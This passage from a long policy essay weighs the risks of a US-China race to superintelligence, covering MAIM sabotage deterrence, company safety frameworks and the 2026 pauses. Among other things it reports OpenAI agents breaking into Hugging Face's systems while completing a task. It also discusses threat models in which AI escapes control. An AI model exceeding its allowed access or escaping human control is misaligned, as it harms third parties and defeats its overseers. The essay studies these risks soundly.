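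The most important simplification is probably that most of the models end when somebody builds AGI or superintelligence. The strongest results also assume that the loser gets nothing. If the loser kept its independence, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might, a state would have much less reason to race. Abraham and colleagues point out that coming second might even be an advantage. But a loser that kept building could cause the catastrophe that the winner had avoided, so a race with no clear end might stay dangerous for longer, even if states had less reason to enter it.

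The models also mostly assume that both sides agree on the payoffs and know that they agree. Suppose in the example above one state puts C at 5 and the other at 1. The less worried state always races. If joining adds no risk, the more worried state races too, although it would have preferred a pause. If joining raises the risk to 25%, it pauses, and its future depends on its rival. Either way, the less worried state has imposed at least a 15% risk of catastrophe on both. Two states that both put C at 5 could keep a pause, but both would race if each mistakenly thought the other put C at 1.

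## Whether racing prevents rival control

Two states can misread each other and race even though neither wants to. A government should therefore ask how much racing would reduce the chance of rival control before it joins a race. In the break-even calculation, this depends on estimates of the rival's chance of building superintelligence first if the state holds back (q) and the state's own chance of winning if it races.

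Advocates of racing usually put both numbers high, which requires four premises: the rival is already racing or about to start, the state can keep its lead by racing, a lead in AI will bring a decisive advantage, and the rival will let the state finish.

The invented figures in the table show how much depends on these premises. The figures are based on the assumptions that rival control is worth 0.6, that only racing risks catastrophe, and that the state loses nothing by coming second unless the rival becomes dominant.

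| Case | Rival builds first if the state holds back (q) | Rival builds first if the state races | Chance that first place brings dominance | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 90% | 10% | 100% | 33% |
| The rival is not racing | 30% | 10% | 100% | 8% |
| The rival races only if provoked | 30% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| The rival steals the technology or sabotages the project | 90% | 40% | 100% | 24% |
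| Nuclear deterrents may survive | 90% | 10% | 50% | 16% |
| Every premise is doubtful | 50% | 40% | 50% | 2% |

A government that believes all four premises should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 33%. If it has doubts about each one, the limit can fall to about 2%, even though none of the estimates in the last row is extreme.

### Whether China is racing

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council said it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The publication Transformer describes how American companies then used these fears, drawing on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators questioning him about a privacy scandal that limits on facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI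 because of China, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. The Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024.

This history is good evidence that the story of a race was profitable, but we can learn little from it about Beijing's plans. Commercial interest explains only part of the story's success. Transformer acknowledges that some of the people who tell the story sincerely believe it. It also discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for two of the research centres that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI.

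In the nuclear arms race, both sides kept their research secret and guarded their technology closely. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see that level of secrecy in AI. They also point out that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

Chinese statements on AI competition are mixed. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has made AGI the company's mission, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*. He met the prime minister in January 2025, but days later a vice-premier said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Economist concludes that the government is betting on a different approach from America's.

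Johnson (2025) disagrees, arguing that Beijing wants both to spread AI through the economy and to reach AGI. He quotes Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes Chinese developers talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The author's impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

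Official Chinese writing often conveys the urgency of a race without naming superintelligence as the goal. Yu Xiaohui, head of a state research academy, wrote in May 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, that Xi Jinping regards faster AI development as a strategic question for the country. In April, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) had written in *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* that China was in the first tier of AI powers and at a "critical window".

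The army's newspaper went further in November, when a commentary by Zhang Xicheng compared preparing for AI warfare to a quiz in which the first contestant to answer gets the points. It warned that an army slightly behind would struggle to catch up. But his examples were drones, data links, and commanders who use new equipment with old habits. An army can compete hard in these areas without anyone in the country trying to build superintelligence.

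*Qiushi* also published the strongest Chinese warning so far, in its November article on AI governance. Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan added that no country could manage such risks alone. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language about existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, although some readers may take it as the journal's view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

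The article proposes faster and better-coordinated regulation, not a slowdown. It attributes the collapse of trust between the great powers to "individual countries" that impose unilateral export controls. The Russian news agency SIA reports from a forum in Hong Kong that Gao Wen, a government adviser on AI, opposes restrictions based on fear. But he would restrict systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals, which are the systems most likely to escape control. In China Daily's interview *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first.

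Party leaders may have a more selfish reason for caution. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026) says that Chen Yixin, who runs China's main intelligence agency, reportedly considers AI an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. A government with that fear would not want an AI it could not control, but it might still want to be the first to have a controllable one.

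The evidence therefore supports a q well below 90% but not near zero. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI or something beyond it, and the government wants Chinese AI to advance quickly. Nobody has produced good evidence that the government has decided to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. The government could decide to do so later, and if the United States paused for ten years, q would have to account for that possibility over all ten years.

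Aschenbrenner's case for racing allows for this. In Situational Awareness he wrote that China would have a clear path to competing "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies that it had not done so in 2024. A highly public American race is one of the most likely things to change that. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the idea that there is a race takes hold. In that case the United States would gain less by racing than q implies, and in the third row of the table it gains nothing.

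### How long a lead can last

80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six months behind, and David Sacks spoke of six to nine months. Other comparisons are between open and closed models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough chips can run it, while a closed model runs only where its owner allows. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195*, in November 2026, that ratings by the company Artificial Analysis show a very large gap between the two kinds, and that no open model yet matches Anthropic's best.

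This gap is an imperfect measure of the distance between the two countries, though people often use it that way because many of the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. American companies release open models too, and a Chinese company may keep its strongest model to itself. Companies also test systems for months before announcing them. Ratings don't translate neatly into time either. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores four points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but we can't tell from that how many months Google would need to catch up.

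A lead also lasts only if the leader can protect it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but Aschenbrenner also thinks China can become competitive unless American laboratories drastically improve their security. A thief who copies a finished model's weights gets the result of years of research without repeating it.

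A developer can copy a rival's work without breaking into its systems. Developers read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. They can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this.

A country that steals an AI model still needs chips to run it. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China has less computing power than the United States, so it might not keep up even if it had the same models. If a stolen system could do AI research, the country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies of it. This advantage depends on export controls that the United States has already loosened, and Zvi repeats allegations, so far unproven, that companies smuggled billions of dollars' worth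 of Nvidia chips into China.

Theft lowers the state's chance of winning, but it can also lower q. If Chinese developers depend on American discoveries, American restraint leaves them with less to copy. With theft, the rival's chance of beating a racing state rises to 40% in the fourth row of the table, and the break-even risk is 24%. If restraint also cut q from 90% to 60%, the break-even risk would be about 10%. A government that takes the warnings about espionage seriously should therefore secure its laboratories before it speeds them up, because otherwise part of what it spends on racing will speed up the rival.

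### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Aschenbrenner's "complete dominance" would require superintelligence to overcome nuclear weapons, and Fearon doubts that it could. Besides the threats AI poses to submarines and mobile launchers, there is what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "fog of war machine", AI that confuses an enemy with a mass of false information. Delaney explains why an attack would probably not disable an entire nuclear arsenal. A state can isolate the computers that control its missiles from all outside networks, which makes a cyberattack very difficult. An attacker could instead send tiny drones to block the launch mechanisms with small explosions, but some drones would fail, and the victim might still launch dozens of warheads.

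Some arithmetic supports him. Independent analysts estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads. If an attack had a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, about six would survive on average, and the chance of disabling them all would be about 0.2%. Even at 99.9% per warhead, at least one would survive nearly half the time. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

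The calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails separately. A superintelligence might find one flaw that disabled all of them, for example in the system that transmits launch orders. But it could not easily test such an attack beforehand, and a leader who relied on the attack would risk losing several cities if the superintelligence was wrong that it would work.

Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh think people can say little about such questions because a superintelligence would have powers that humans have traditionally attributed to gods. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence in Fearon's conclusion, but it doesn't justify confidence in Aschenbrenner's.

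Even a brilliant design for a missile shield would take factories, launch sites and years of tests to turn into a working system. Rivals could see much of this work and respond by building more missiles or hiding them better. AI might also help them protect their missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

If deterrents survive, China could build superintelligence first and still be unable to conquer the United States. This lowers the chance that finishing first gives the rival control, as in the fifth row of the table, without changing q. It also lowers the value of winning, because an American superintelligence could not force China to accept American terms. The argument applies much less to Taiwan and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons and rely on American protection.

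### What the rival might do in response

Suppose the United States builds larger data centres only to protect itself. Chinese officials cannot be sure of that, so they build more too, and American officials take this as proof that they were right to worry. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

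AI probably makes the dilemma worse. Satellites can't measure a model's abilities the way they could count missile silos, and even developers' own tests are unreliable. Rendall and colleagues warn that the two sides may therefore disagree about who is stronger, and that both might enter a war expecting to win. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing how weak it was, because the other had planted malicious code in its military systems.

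A state that expects to fall permanently behind may decide to fight while it still can. Fearon's 1995 work on the causes of war gives a reason negotiation may not prevent this. A rising state can promise not to abuse its future power, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once it has the power. Delaney sees the same problem with AI. The United States could build its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. But it might not want to bind itself so firmly, and Chinese leaders might not believe that it had.

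The historical evidence is mixed on how often such fears lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but America did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons then, but an attack on either country's data centres today would be an attack on a nuclear power. However, America may also have a stronger motive to attack now, because a Chinese superintelligence might threaten its survival in a way that a single Chinese bomb did not.

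Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would start a war now. Officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They might reconsider if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Most of the danger may come from a crisis that begins elsewhere. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a race would give both sides another reason to fight over it.

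### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman grant advocates of racing two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, without which nobody would need to win the race. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival, since otherwise a rival would have no clear motive to enter the race.

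A rival that accepts both premises must regard an American project as a threat to its existence, so it has a reason to stop the project before it is finished. Chinese leaders might hope that a cyberattack, or a few conventional missiles aimed at data centres and chip factories, would remove the American lead without starting a general war. They could be wrong, but they might still prefer that risk to certain subjection.

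Katzke and Futerman find three situations in which a state could race without this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, though that would contradict the second premise. The state might hide its project, though Katzke and Futerman think the necessary scale makes that nearly impossible. Or its rivals might expect to win and so not need to attack.

The last possibility is a problem for advocates of racing. A large lead makes a state likely to win if nobody interferes, which gives its rival the strongest motive to interfere. With a small lead, the state is fairly safe from attack but may well lose. The first row of the table, in which the state wins 90% of the time and nobody attacks it, may therefore describe a situation that could not last.

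Katzke and Futerman's argument does not establish that racing is always worse than holding back. If racing also brings a 10% chance of war, an outcome worth 0.3 on the same scale, the break-even risk in the first row falls from 33% to 29%. At a 30% chance of war, it falls to 18%. The risk of war alone would rule out racing only if the chance of war was above about 48%. A government with the beliefs in that row could accept much of their argument and still race.

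The risk of losing control of the AI strengthens their case. They take no position on how likely this is, but note that an AI that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its makers. A state would have to get past the danger of war, then keep control of the system, and then prevent the concentration of power from destroying its own democracy. A government that thought it had an 80% chance at each step would give itself only about a 50% chance of getting through all three.

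Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence, but they do not object to the United States staying ahead in technology generally, which they describe as the dominant view in American politics. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, because the same companies pursue both in the same data centres, which a nervous rival will be watching.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of attack to deter states from trying to seize a monopoly on superintelligence. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would hold back because its rivals would sabotage the attempt, much as nuclear powers don't fire first because the other side would fire back. Rivals could start by quietly corrupting the training of a model and, if that failed, destroy data centres.

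Rivals would have a reason to do this whether they expected the project to succeed or fail. If it succeeded, its owner could dominate them, and if the owner lost control, everyone would be in danger. Wang has since become blunter about the danger of losing control. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humans could control AI that improved itself without limits.

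Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers. To keep that relationship stable, they suggest that governments tell each other which steps would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

Researchers at RAND, IAPS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responded in their own names, and many were doubtful. Delaney and his IAPS colleague Peter Wildeford called their 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of MIRI asked what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. Delaney later collected the arguments on both sides and estimated the chance that each premise holds if the earlier ones do.

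| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason to doubt it | A reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear weapons may still protect China | A small lead could grow very quickly once AI does AI research |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | Attacks could lead to war, or China may expect to catch up anyway | States will take large risks to stay independent |
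| The United States backs down | About 60% | It may think that China is bluffing, or move its AI underground | Most Americans care more about avoiding a nuclear war |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it holds the United States back. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to give way, the situation most likely to end in a major war. Delaney's first two figures imply a 42% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by six months or more, about the size of the American lead. If a delay that long cut the American chance of winning from 90% to 50%, the overall chance would fall to about 73%.

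The most serious objection to MAIM is probably that nobody knows when to attack. A nuclear launch is a single event that both sides would recognize, but AI improves a little at a time. A state could add computing power in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, until it was too late for a rival to stop it. Defenders of MAIM answer that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and it is more careful as a result. China could also start with minor cyberattacks, which would make its limits clear before anything worse happened.

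A rival that threatens sabotage also needs to see what it is threatening. Delaney suggests that governments that favour MAIM should not give their laboratories the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals that can look inside are less likely to resort to missiles. But weaker security also makes theft easier, so a government can't fully protect its lead and fully reassure its rival with the same security policy.

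MAIM also changes q. If China can sabotage an American project, the United States can sabotage a Chinese one, so a state that holds back can still try to stop its rival. Suppose the threat of American sabotage cut q from 90% to 60%, and racing still left the rival a 10% chance of coming first. The break-even risk would fall from 33% to 21%. Whether the threat is safer than racing depends on how likely the threat is to start a war. Delaney points out that people who think nuclear war would be far worse than an American victory may prefer a race, while people who think alignment needs a very long pause may prefer MAIM despite the danger.

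### What a lead could buy

Advocates of racing argue that a lead gives a state time for alignment work, which is a better reason to race than the hope of conquering everyone else. Aschenbrenner adds that a state with a lead could bargain from strength and oversee an international safety regime. On this view, a state that falls behind early loses the power to slow anyone down.

Recent events give the argument some support. In *AI #197*, Zvi describes American agencies and technology companies urging organizations to move quickly to new forms of encryption after advances in cryptography. He warns that AI will gain other unforeseen capabilities, and that some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Banks and hospitals may have time to protect themselves if the first system able to break a common code belongs to a company that reports the weakness,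 but they would have no time if that system were an open model that anyone could download.

This is a reason to have a lead, but a state that keeps its lead by cutting safety work may have no spare time left to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work costs too little to matter much to the race, and might even help. If that is true of the measures a state needs, the state can take them and stay ahead, so it has little reason to accept extra risk. But if superintelligence needs years of testing, a six-month lead will not be long enough.

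A lead is also harder to use for testing if others can steal the technology. Suppose the United States finishes a powerful system and stops for three months to test it. A spy who copies the weights during that time gives China the same system, and China may run it without waiting for the tests. The value of a pause therefore depends on how secure the system is during those months, when it is most worth stealing.

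Rendall and colleagues question the bargaining part of Aschenbrenner's plan. Even if China let the United States finish building superintelligence, Washington might not be able to frighten Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm it without unacceptable losses, though Aschenbrenner seems to assume it could do one or the other. China may be most willing to bargain before the United States is powerful enough to ignore its objections.

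Delaney offers one reason for hope. He distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state get its way, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so while losing almost nothing. The United States might have a decisive advantage and still prefer a deal, since a confrontation would use up resources and reduce its trade, and a few surviving missiles could destroy American cities. But Chinese leaders would have to trust American leaders to reason the same way.

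A state could also try to keep its options open without committing to a race. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND paper that recommends this strategy, which it calls "Freedom of Action". The strategy aims to secure an American advantage while ensuring that humanity survives and keeps its agency. The United States would fund safety research and ways to monitor the most advanced AI at home and abroad, develop technology to verify possible agreements, and prepare emergency plans. Most of this would be useful whether the country later raced or paused, and none of it requires a dangerous system. However, the strategy postpones the choice between racing and pausing, and a country that waited too long could lose some of its options to a faster rival.

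The United States can also lengthen its lead by slowing China down. Limits on chip exports should raise the chance of winning without directly making the American project more dangerous, because they do not force American developers to hurry. Their main drawback is political. The same *Qiushi* article that warned of a threat to human survival listed export controls among the causes of the distrust that blocks joint risk assessment and military AI limits. Export controls may therefore give the United States more time for safety work but make China less willing to help with it.

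## Limits that depend on what rivals do

A state that slows its rival with export controls may lose the rival's cooperation and have to decide alone how much risk to accept. It can set a fixed limit, which it keeps whatever others do, or a conditional limit, which it relaxes if rivals go further. If cooperation is still possible, it can negotiate a joint limit that binds everyone. The most detailed examples of fixed and conditional limits come from AI companies, which compete with each other much as states do.

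### Why Anthropic gave up a fixed limit

In 2023 Anthropic published a safety policy that grouped safeguards into levels and required a higher level for more capable models. Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities outpaced safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer. The requirement applied regardless of what competitors did. But Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

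Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in February 2026, and kept the new approach in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic argues there that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

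According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A government that had promised to stop at a 1% risk of catastrophe would face the same temptation if its rival was close behind. It would rather hear from an adviser who estimated the risk at 0.9% than from one who estimated it at 2%.

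A fixed limit still has advantages. A state can apply it without knowing how far ahead its rival is, and outsiders can more easily tell whether the state has kept to it. In a trust game, it can also reassure a rival that would hold back if it were sure the other side would too, though a rival that only wants to win can exploit the limit.

### What the companies promise now

Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. Some of its promises depend on what its competitors do. The most important of these apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or could dramatically speed up AI progress.

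OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause on rivals that covers models with "High" or "Critical" capabilities. These capabilities could contribute to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Situation | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
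| Every competitor at that level can show that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under certain conditions |

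Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in a close race with a careless competitor, and that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but it does not promise to do so. A contest between the United States and China would probably be this kind of race, since they are months apart and neither trusts the other's safeguards.

OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has acted. It may then lower its safeguards only if this does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also say publicly what it is doing, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to back up that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but in September it classified its Astra model using the existing thresholds.

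Google DeepMind says more generally, in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), that some safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. This is a claim about how well the safeguards work, and it doesn't by itself permit the company to relax them. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google still raised its security level for three types of dangerous capability in September.

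### The case for counting only extra risk

All these clauses assume that a developer should answer for the risk it adds. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has an independent 10% chance. The total risk is 11.8% if both go ahead and 10% if only the rival does. The careful developer therefore adds 1.8 percentage points, so a rule that made it stop because the total risk was above 10% would achieve very little.

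Stopping could even raise the total risk. If the careful developer continued, and its published safety research cut the rival's risk from 10% to 7%, the total would fall to 8.9%. Anthropic relies on this possibility when it says that a developer that fell behind would no longer be able to do safety research. The benefit depends on rivals adopting the research, which a rival in a hurry may not do.

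The argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so if one company offers an unguarded model, good safeguards on all the others protect hardly anyone. Security against theft works similarly when several companies have equally capable models. Google DeepMind (2025) called it a "collective-action problem", in which one company's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them.

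Loss of control is different because each system is a separate danger. A developer that keeps its own system from escaping removes the danger from that system, even if a rival's system later escapes. A state therefore cannot use a rival's carelessness as a general excuse for its own.

### Why the total may have no ceiling

If each actor measures its risk against the others', all of them can obey their limits while the total risk keeps rising. Suppose ten developers each accept up to 2 percentage points of extra risk, and each releases a system with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. All ten comply, and the total risk is 18%. If each releases five such systems, the total is 64%.

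A limit that depends on rivals' behavior can also loosen over time. Under OpenAI's clause, a company whose safeguards are much better than a careless rival's may lower them to slightly above the rival's level, provided the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. If the rival then becomes more careless, the company may lower them again, so the most careless developer would in effect set the standard for every company with the same clause. Each adjustment might add only half a percentage point to the risk, which someone could argue is not meaningful, but twenty adjustments would add about 10 points.

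Counting only the risk each state adds to its rival's can miss the whole danger when their risks overlap. Suppose two states use the same training method, which has a 10% chance of failing disastrously for both. Each can truthfully say that it adds no risk, because the other would cause the catastrophe anyway. Their added risks sum to zero, yet the total risk is 10% and would fall to zero if both stopped.

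The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes whether he dies, so neither did wrong if acts are judged only by the difference they make. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. By that standard, a state cannot excuse its project merely by pointing out that its rival has one too.

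Defenders of extra-risk limits can reply that a fixed limit doesn't cap the total risk either if only one actor follows it. That is true, and the problem is therefore the lack of a shared limit. In the example with overlapping dangers, no rule adopted by one state alone would lower the total risk, because either state could create the full 10% risk by itself.

Another reply is that an actor's extra risk should include all the risk that would not exist without its choice, including risk from the haste it causes in others. In the earlier example, the careful developer's extra risk was 1.8 percentage points. If its progress also frightened the rival into cutting corners, raising the rival's risk from 10% to 13%, the careful developer's extra risk would be 4.7 points. Governments and companies that claim to add little risk usually leave this effect out.

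Disclosure can limit abuse of the argument that a developer adds little to the danger from its rivals. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the extra risk is small. If the company uses the argument as part of its case for going ahead, it must also explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report, which the chief executive and safety officer can normally approve themselves. But the policy sets no level of total risk at which the board must refuse approval.

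A state could adopt two limits, one on extra risk and one on the absolute risk of its own project. With an absolute limit of 5%, for example, it would stop when its project's risk reached 5%, however reckless its rival was. This wouldn't cap the world's risk, but it would keep the state from accepting ever more risk in response to its rival. The drawback is that the state might have to stop in a race it could have won.

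### Spending a lead

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead is an example of using up a lead. If a state is six months ahead and its rival keeps to its normal speed, the leader can stop for up to about six months before the rival catches up, and can use that time for safety work. Slowing down instead of stopping does not allow a longer delay, because at half speed the lead lasts a year but the leader still loses only six months of progress. If it wants to finish two months ahead, it can delay by only four months.

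Suppose the United States leads China by six months, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and safety research halves that risk every year. The table shows how fast China could advance without overtaking the United States before the pause ended.

| Length of American pause | Highest Chinese speed, compared with normal | Risk after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 200% | 17% |
| 6 months | 100% | 14% |
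| 12 months | 50% | 10% |
| 24 months | 25% | 5% |

The lead alone is enough to reduce the risk from 20% to 14%. To reduce it to 10%, the United States would also need China to move at half its normal speed, whether through export controls, better security at American laboratories or an agreement.

The pause would have to be shorter if AI is already speeding up research. Suppose that halfway through closing the gap, China built systems that made its work five times faster. It would cover the first half in three months and the second in about 18 days, so the United States would have to resume after 3.6 months instead of six. The pause could last longer than six months if, as ChinaTalk argues, Chinese developers depend on following American ones.

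A state that pauses too early may use up its lead before it builds a dangerous system, but if it waits too long, the system may already be out of control. Anthropic's version of the promise adds another uncertainty because it ends when the company no longer believes its lead is "significant", a word it doesn't define. A company with a six-month lead that considered anything under four months insignificant could pause for only two months.

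### Amodei's proposal and the official response

Amodei wants an "extra year or two" of alignment work, which is two to four times as long as a six-month lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed three steps toward getting that time: AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally.

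Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A company can do this alone because it gives up privacy more than speed. Coordinating the pace is harder because if three companies slow down and a fourth doesn't, the fourth takes their customers and perhaps their lead. Competing companies that agree to delay their products may also break competition law unless the government allows the agreement.

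The government could enforce a common pace, but Trump refused to slow development. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not legally binding, so a company that broke it to get ahead would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty.

Trump's objection that the United States must not lose its lead is a reason to reject a two-year pause while China continues at full speed, but a poor reason to reject a delay that fits within the lead. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that companies voluntarily share models with an American-led standards body for review up to 30 days before release. The review might later become mandatory. Even if it delayed every release by the full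 30 days, it would use about a sixth of a six-month lead.

The reviewers Hassabis proposes would test models for attempts to get round safeguards and for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. The rules would apply to models from any country, and he hopes this could start an international consensus. But an American body could not make a Chinese company submit a model that it used only in China.

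### What the pauses of 2026 show

In 2026, OpenAI paused work on one of its models on its own. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while trying to complete a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls.

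By 18 August OpenAI had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. A wider pause followed later that month, and training resumed on 1 October.

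Google acted before any incident of its own became public. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being. That restricted who could use the model, but a company can keep developing a system it hasn't released.

These decisions show that some pauses are possible despite competition. OpenAI's stated reasons also implied a fixed limit. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. She did not make the pause depend on what competitors were doing, although a clause in the framework would have allowed OpenAI to consider them.

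However, the pauses were short compared with the one Amodei wants. Two weeks is about 8% of a six-month lead. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since a company whose agents break into other companies' computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers. A state might well accept a few weeks' delay after an accident that everyone has seen, but the pauses are little evidence that it would accept a year's delay because of a catastrophe that experts only predict.

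They also show how much a company can change its own limit. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decided what was adequate, judged whether it had met that standard, and began rewriting the framework while still applying it. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows that by 5 November, five weeks after training resumed, it had published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra and announced GPT-6 Cyber. Its judgments may have been right each time, but outsiders had to rely largely on what it told them.

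Some safety measures slow development so little that a leading state could keep them up for years. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that slowed all of a state's AI development in proportion, its rival would gain about one month in every six, and a six-month lead would last three years. A rival's progress therefore does not justify leaving out this type of monitoring.

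### What an agreement would have to measure

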